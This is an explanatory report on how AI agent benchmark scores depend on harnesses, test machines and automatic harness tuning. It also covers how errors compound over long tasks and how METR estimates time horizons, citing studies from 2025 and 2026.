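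The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The alternative, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000. The adapter run was probably cheaper because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

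OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed the conversation.

The Next Web's headline about GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games, so the model still had to discover the rules. However, its 99.9% score with the adapter shouldn't be compared with another model's score in the standard harness, because that model might also improve with better memory. ARC Prize published Astra's scores in both harnesses on launch day, but the opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher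 one.

### Tools and error messages

SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing code. According to Guo and colleagues, it was the first demonstration that better tools can raise a coding score without a better model. HAL's generalist harness, by contrast, uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark.

Other models also did much worse in the generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost about 48 points. With 50 tasks and mostly single runs, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but GPT-5's 34-point drop is 17 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. A model that resolves nearly half the issues in one harness can clearly program, so many of its failures in the other probably came from trouble operating the tools. The models may also have done less work in the generalist harness, where Sonnet 4.5's run cost $128, compared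 with $506 in SWE-Agent.

The paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark scored higher than a generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one of them would have favoured one company's models.

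The HAL team also used a language model to search the agents' logs and found that on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. The harness determines what the model sees after a failed call. An error message that names the faulty argument shows the model what to correct, while a page of raw error text may not.

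A flaw in the harness can make a score unreliable. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. One harness instead required them to return an answer and set a separate flag to "false". Some models then explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. Another harness, included in τ-bench's official code, had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. HAL's researchers found this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

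Adding tools can raise or lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of about two points on SWE-bench Pro from adding WarpGrep, a separate agent that searches the code. They also cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two. Both figures come from companies with something to promote, and neither is strong evidence of a general rule.

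### Limits, retries and self-checks

Every harness has to stop an attempt eventually, and the same limit affects some models more than others. Removing the cost limit on SWE-bench Pro more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum length for a reply. The run did not use a setting that allows longer replies, so some of those failures might have been avoidable.

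Letting the model reason more helps less reliably. In HAL's tests, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but a large, dependable benefit would have shown up more often.

A harness may retry a request that failed because of a network fault, which only keeps the fault from lowering the score. It may also retry the whole task after a poor result, as the simple baselines did on HumanEval, which gives the agent another attempt.

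In HAL's logs, agents that tested their work before submitting it were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that recovered from an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. These are correlations, and checking work or recovering from errors is easier on some tasks than others, so adding a checking step to a harness may bring a much smaller gain.

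### The test machine

Agents in coding benchmarks run programs that need memory. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processing power. When the software shut down any container that exceeded the recommended amount, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. With no limit, they affected 0.5%, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

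Only part of this gain came from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount removed most errors but barely changed the success rate, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that needed more memory.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing several large data-analysis packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code for the solution. Others do the calculation with Python's standard library, which needs very little memory. Which models pass can therefore depend on how much memory the machine provides.

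The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, giving agents five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups match.

The way the harness connects to the model can also change the score. Epoch AI cites MiniMax, a Chinese developer, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the one most providers support. When Epoch tested open models, it found that some hosting companies returned empty or cut-off replies, which a benchmark can easily count as the model's mistakes.

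### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of models and harnesses by testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted the tasks twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps.

The minimal harness keeps the full history, offers every tool with a long description, and passes on raw error messages. The improved harness summarises older steps and retrieves the most relevant ones. It also offers fewer tools, explains errors, resends failed requests and rejects empty patches. The full harness adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and contradictions, and can return the agent to an earlier saved state.

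| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

According to the researchers' reading of the logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier information or broke code that had worked. The improved harness reduced these problems. The full harness caught further mistakes, such as a test command that hadn't run any tests. It raised GLM-5.1's score by nine points but Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5, and Kimi K2.6's total running time rose from 11.0 to 20.7 hours.

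Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of each model's scores across the harnesses, which averages 18.5, and the variance of each harness's scores across the models, which averages 2.4. The ratio is 7.8. They take this as support for their thesis that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. (Variance squares the differences. In ordinary percentage points, the harness effect is about 2.8 times as large.)

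The experiment is good evidence that a harness can matter. All three models improved with each harness upgrade, and the average score rose by ten points from the minimal harness to the full one. The ratio is much less informative because it depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers picked. They chose models with nearly identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to differ widely. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the same calculation would have made the models look more than five times as important as the harnesses.

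HAL's results show the same dependence on which models are compared. With the SWE-Agent harness, its leaderboard lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at 24% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with high reasoning effort, at 72%. That 48-point spread is as large as the biggest harness gap that Zhang and colleagues cite, though they describe HAL's gaps between harnesses as much larger than the spread between models within either harness.

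The differences between models in the experiment are also close to the sampling error. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between two agents' results, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about five points, or slightly less if each agent runs twice. No two models in the same harness differ by more than five points, so the experiment could hardly measure the gap in the ratio's denominator.

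The two runs are surprisingly close, differing by at most one point in all nine combinations. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs on the full 500 tasks, which would correspond to more than three points on 100 tasks. Either these models were unusually consistent or the two runs weren't fully independent.

The paper's evidence on rankings is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and find that the order reverses in six of nine cases. Six is the maximum possible. Two models can be in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must give the same order for any pair of models, and each pair of models can reverse at most twice. If every ranking were random, the expected number of reversals would be 4.5, and all six would occur 47% of the time. Three almost tied models would be expected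 to produce this result.

In the table, the harness alone accounts for about 87% of the variance among the nine scores, the model alone for 3%, and particular combinations of model and harness for the remaining 10%, some of which must be noise. So there is little sign that these harnesses suited some models much better than others, even though GLM-5.1 gained the most.

### Finished products and automatic tuning

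The minimal harness in that experiment was deliberately poor, and even the full harness produced low scores by current standards. Developers rarely compare models in such basic software, so the difference between finished products may be a better guide to the harness's effect on scores.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long AI research and development tasks, such as speeding up a program. The tasks take up to 12 hours each. They ran each model in Claude Code, in the open-source harness OpenCode, and in its developer's own product. The models ranked in the same order whichever harness was used. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching from Claude Code to another harness raised GPT-5.5's average score by at most 0.019 and Kimi's by at most 0.055. In Claude Code, Opus scored 0.076 higher than GPT-5.5.

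The harness mostly affected consistency. Each model's best score in three runs varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses, while Kimi's average improved more because it had fewer bad runs. That gain is useful to anyone who can run the model only once.

Rankings also tend to stay similar when a benchmark changes, if the agents vary widely in ability. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, report that repairing faulty Terminal-Bench tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This is only indirect evidence about harnesses, because the repairs changed the tasks.

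Several research groups have tried to improve harnesses automatically. A model reads records of earlier attempts, rewrites the prompts, tools or control code, reruns the benchmark, and repeats. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out two problems with results like this. The tuning uses many attempts at the tasks, so a fair comparison should give the original harness the same number of attempts. And if the method tunes and scores the harness on the same tasks, the gain may not carry over to others.

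The AHE experiment used three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness that had only a basic prompt and a command-line tool. The part of AHE that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere was turned off, so this was not a test of the complete method. Each approach had a budget of five rounds or attempts, and none could see the hidden tests. The table gives the average score for the three models.

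| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt with the basic harness | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, with the model choosing one | 72.3% |
| Five attempts in sequence, each revising the last | 69.3% |
| Tuning one harness for all tasks | 67.4% |
| Tuning a harness separately for each task | 71.8% |

Using the computation for separate attempts worked best on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 got its highest score (76.0%) when the harness was tuned for each task. Tuning one shared harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

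Tuning the shared harness with access to the test results raised the average single-attempt score by about two points, but the gain disappeared on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tuned the harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to pick the best version and tested it on the other 34. The average was 63.2% before and after. Each of the 34 tasks is worth almost three points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but one like the seven points reported for AHE would probably have shown up.

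Their explanation is that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The basic harness's scores of 70% to 75% with the two larger models support this, though the researchers didn't compare it with a wide range of hand-built harnesses. Their explanation would also explain why a model's failures on this benchmark are hard to fix by rewriting the software around the model.

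Games gave the opposite result. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its own harness while it played, for example by writing a tool that compares two screens. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. On five long strategy and simulation games, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. These games give frequent feedback and have unfamiliar rules, so the agent has more to learn and build into its harness. But the agent adapted to each game separately, so the results don't show that it produced a better harness for games in general.

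Li and colleagues tuned a harness for the model LongCat-2.0 on three system optimisation tasks, which raised its average score by 0.12. The same harness raised the score by 0.06 on other system optimisation tasks and by 0.03 with GPT-5.5, but brought no clear improvement in unrelated areas.

### Choosing and disclosing a harness

The simplest remedy is to run every model in one fixed harness. Differences in score then can't come from different tools or prompts, and other researchers can repeat the test. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, although it may suit some models better than others. A standard harness can also understate what the best models can do. HAL's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in its own harness. About a week later, it reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model did far better with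 Claude Code, especially after some grading errors were corrected. Standard harnesses can also change over time. Epoch AI made major changes to its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so comparisons across that date need care.

Running each model in its best harness gives a better estimate of what a customer can get from it. However, a developer with more engineers or a larger testing budget may score higher with a weaker model. Tuning a harness to the benchmark can also raise the score without making the product more useful. Commercial products change often, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

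A grid of models and harnesses provides both kinds of information. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two of each, with the tasks, machines and stopping rules held constant. Their own grid cost $216 in model fees, but other benchmarks are far more expensive. HAL's researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online-Mind2Web tests because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and a grid would multiply that. A cheaper compromise is to publish one score in a common harness and another in the developer's preferred one, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

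Disclosure costs the least. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and harness, which at least prevents readers from crediting the model alone. Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed "harness card" that covers:

- the machine, time limits and maximum number of steps
- the tools, their descriptions and their error messages
- what the harness keeps, summarises or retrieves
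- the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping
- the logs available after a run
- any self-checks or validation of the output
- the agent's permissions and when a person has to approve an action

Anthropic recommends publishing both the test machine's guaranteed resources and the limit at which the software shuts down a container. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits by running the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then choosing a level that didn't affect the scores. Its version numbers now also show whether old results are still valid. Changing the agent's resources requires new runs, changing the grader requires only regrading, and changing the documentation requires neither.

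A harness card wouldn't let a reader calculate how much each setting changed the score. It also wouldn't stop a developer from trying ten harnesses and publishing the best result, a problem Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may be reluctant to reveal details of their products. But without disclosure, nobody else can check whether two scores are comparable.

### What a score costs

A harness can raise a score by using more computation, so results should include the cost. On Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, but their accuracy differed by about two percentage points. HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was one of the marked agents on only one of the nine benchmarks.

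A buyer may reasonably choose a lower-scoring model if the job doesn't justify the higher price. In Li and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at an estimated $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at $16.50.

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. HAL therefore reports tokens as well. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient choices on three of eight benchmarks by tokens, but on only one by price.

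Token counts alone don't determine cost, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. HAL's cost figures for SWE-bench Verified Mini ignore these discounts, so they overstate what a user would pay to run SWE-Agent, which uses them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching from the minimal to the improved harness reduced Kimi K2.6's token use from 60.4 million to 43.7 million but raised its cost from $24.29 to $30.45. One possible reason is that when a harness keeps rewriting its history, less of the text qualifies for the discount. Reporting new input, reused input and output tokens separately would let readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

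## Task length and the compounding of errors

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake that ruins it. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair an error. The agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

If $p$ is 0.99, the agent completes 90% of tasks with 11 steps, about as many as the pages an expert visited per WebShop purchase, but only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. To complete half of the 100-step tasks, it needs a $p$ of about 0.993. The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$ is

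$$n_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}\approx\frac{\ln(1/s)}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. Since the error rate $1-p$ is in the denominator, halving it doubles the task length an agent can manage.

| Success per step | 11 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

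Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a single-step test, but lets it manage tasks ten times as long. Short benchmarks therefore measure differences between reliable agents poorly. The agents in the last two rows are four points apart on 11-step tasks, but on 1,000-step tasks one succeeds more than a third of the time and the other almost never does.

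### Adding numbers without a mistake

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the researchers supply the plan and the knowledge, the model only has to carry out the steps.

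All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. If its accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% per turn or lower, which doesn't fit its near-perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers judged each update from the model's previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

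To find out why models become less accurate over a long task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history was part of the problem. Adding errors reduced accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that developers train language models to continue a text consistently with what came before, and another wrong answer is consistent with a run of wrong answers.

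Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the history, which a harness can do, helped the models that didn't reason.

The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and measured the most that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. In the $p^n$ model, 80% success requires a per-step accuracy of 99.81% for 120 steps and 99.99% for 2,176 steps, so a gain of less than 0.2 percentage points per step allows a task 18 times as long.

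A spreadsheet could do this task, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks often have several correct routes, and the agent can sometimes notice and undo an error.

### When the success rate per step changes

Even with reasoning, the success rate per step isn't constant. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave reasoning models a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Under the $p^n$ model, an agent should do equally well on the first 24 steps in both versions. Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

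The same effect appeared in three further experiments on new problems, including one with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps dropped by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the effect in Qwen and about half in gpt-oss. A per-step success rate measured on short tasks can therefore overstate the rate on long ones.

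Repairing errors reduces this compounding. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage is $(1-p)(1-r)$. With $p=0.99$ and $r=0.8$, success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 82%. Coding agents have good opportunities to repair mistakes because they can run tests and read error messages. The customer-service agent in τ-bench could not repair its mistake after using up the only exchange its customer was allowed.

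Dividing a task into parts also helps if the agent can check each part. Suppose it splits the 100 steps into ten parts, checks each one perfectly and may redo each failed part once. Its chance of finishing is then 91%. Without the check, it wouldn't know which part to redo.

A task with a hundred commands and clear feedback may be easier than one with ten irreversible decisions, so the number of steps alone is a weak guide to difficulty.

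### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task that takes a person time $t$ is then

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. For 80% success, the task could take a person no more than 19 minutes, and for 99% no more than 52 seconds.

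This simple formula fitted METR's 2025 data well, but Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the reason is an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if $k$ is 1, which gives Ord's formula, and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% point, and worse on shorter ones.

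Zhao shows that data on success by task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate drops as it gets further into a task, because the long tasks and the short ones are different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete 74% of ten-minute tasks, 61% of 20-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate within each task never changes, but success falls quickly at first and then slowly because the agent fails nearly all the difficult tasks that take an hour or more.

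Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the failure comes from tasks the agent can never do. Zhao cites an anonymous 2026 paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. But that result assumes that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on its length, and Zhao's experiments show that identical steps can become harder when the task is longer. Ord's formula is still a useful approximation of how success falls with length across a set of tasks, but whether agents fail more or less often as a single task goes on remains unsettled.

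### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The calculation works like this:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software. The version from January 2026 has 228.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks while METR times them, typically with about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
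3. Each model attempts the tasks several times without help.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its probability of success $P$ to the human time $t$.
5. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

The fraction on the left gives the odds of success, $\alpha$ reflects the model's general ability, and $\beta$ determines how much the odds shrink each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the odds are 1 to 1 and the left side is zero, so $t_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

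METR calculates an agent's time horizon without counting how long the agent works, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes or take all night.

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the task has to be much shorter:

$$t_{80}=t_{50}\cdot2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

According to METR figures quoted by a LessWrong user called tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks that take them 25 minutes. Moving from even odds to 4 to 1 therefore takes almost two and a half halvings of task length, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.57. Each doubling of human time cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. Given the same 50% figure, Ord's half-life formula would put the 80% point at 44 minutes.

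METR (2026) warns that the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a curve with only two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Ord notes that at 99% success, a Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the two fit the data about equally well. Published time horizons are therefore not a reliable way to decide which jobs an agent will almost never fail.

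### The update of November 2026

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, describes her January forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks had become too easy. Only 19 of them would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once.

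METR published new estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report also says that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that would mean tenfold growth in a year. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months.

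Models did much worse on two tasks that required judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tasks are a small sample, and neither gives a time horizon that could go on the same chart. But one would expect this gap because developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and dependable signal of success. A test suite provides that signal, and a new research idea usually doesn't. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

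The "working week" is therefore a week of well-specified, checkable work, mainly in software. It doesn't mean a model could replace an employee for a week, because employees spend much of their time deciding what to do.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and checked how well each version of the curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

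Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten. More flexible versions of the standard curve beat it on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's chart seems to track a real improvement in ability, even where the minutes aren't meaningful. It is unclear whether human time will keep predicting difficulty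 for tasks that take several weeks.

The time a task takes a person also predicts its difficulty for agents less well outside software. METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on a desktop computer, 76.3% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Clicking through windows and reading a screen can be quick for a person but slow for an agent.

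### How accurate are the human times?

The human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. These estimates are more common among the long tasks, on which the latest horizons depend most. METR also averages the times of successful attempts only. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who struggle are more likely to give up.

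*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

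If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the published data aren't enough to rule this out. If so, their times would be shorter than an ordinary engineer's, and the chart would understate the recent growth.

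The doubling time is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, and METR's revisions are consistent with this. When METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%, which is small for a quantity that doubles in four months.

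A stable past trend is still weak evidence about the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves that matched the existing data equally well but diverged widely beyond it. Moss also found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether the task is of typical difficulty for its length or picked at random. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own research work.

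Cotra raises a different problem, that human time may stop being a useful measure for very long tasks. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people rarely works, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. If agents can divide such projects well and keep good records, an agent that reliably completes two-week jobs might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning the division can take months and people work better when they understand the whole project.

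### The older benchmarks by human time

Human time gives a rough common scale for the benchmarks, although the figures come from different people and methods.

| Benchmark | Human time | Sustained work involved |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 110 seconds on average | A short errand on one or a few sites |
| WebShop | About 14 minutes on average, on the real Amazon site | Reading about a product or two and choosing options |
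| SWE-bench Verified | Under an hour for 91% of tasks (estimated) | Finding and fixing a small bug |
| OSWorld 2.0 | From under 30 minutes to over 2 hours (estimated) | Long sequences of actions in desktop software |
| SWE-bench Pro | Hours to days (the designers' description) | Changes that must fit together across files |
| METR's 228 tasks | Up to about 30 hours | Software jobs of up to several days |

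HumanEval's single-answer problems would probably take a programmer a few minutes each and can't measure sustained work. WebArena and WebShop can show whether an agent gets lost after a few pages, but not whether it loses track of its goal after two hours. WebShop's average human time also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a weak indicator of difficulty, at least for software tasks.

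An agent could score 91% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task estimated to take an engineer more than an hour. Only three tasks are estimated to take more than four hours, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent can do a full day's work.

OSWorld 2.0 is a better test of endurance than its human completion times suggest. Even in its shortest category, tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, agents averaged more than 150 steps on about four-fifths of the tasks. An agent that succeeded at each step 99% of the time and never corrected its mistakes would get through 150 steps 22% of the time.

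## How far scores predict real work

A benchmark score could predict how often agents succeed at real work, how they rank against each other, or how fast they improve. It can predict one of these accurately but not another. Suppose two agents score 80% and 60% on a coding benchmark but complete 40% and 30% of a company's programming jobs. The benchmark ranks them correctly but overstates their success rates at the company by a factor of two. If both agents then gain ten percentage points on the benchmark and five at the company, the benchmark also overstates how fast they improve.

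Most studies of real work test whether benchmark scores predict a model's level of performance. There is less evidence on whether they predict how models rank or how fast models improve, because testing a ranking requires several models and testing the rate of improvement requires results over many months.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

SWE-bench Verified grades patches with tests, while a real project relies on its maintainers' judgment. In March 2026, METR compared the two by asking four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers treated the patches like ordinary pull requests and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

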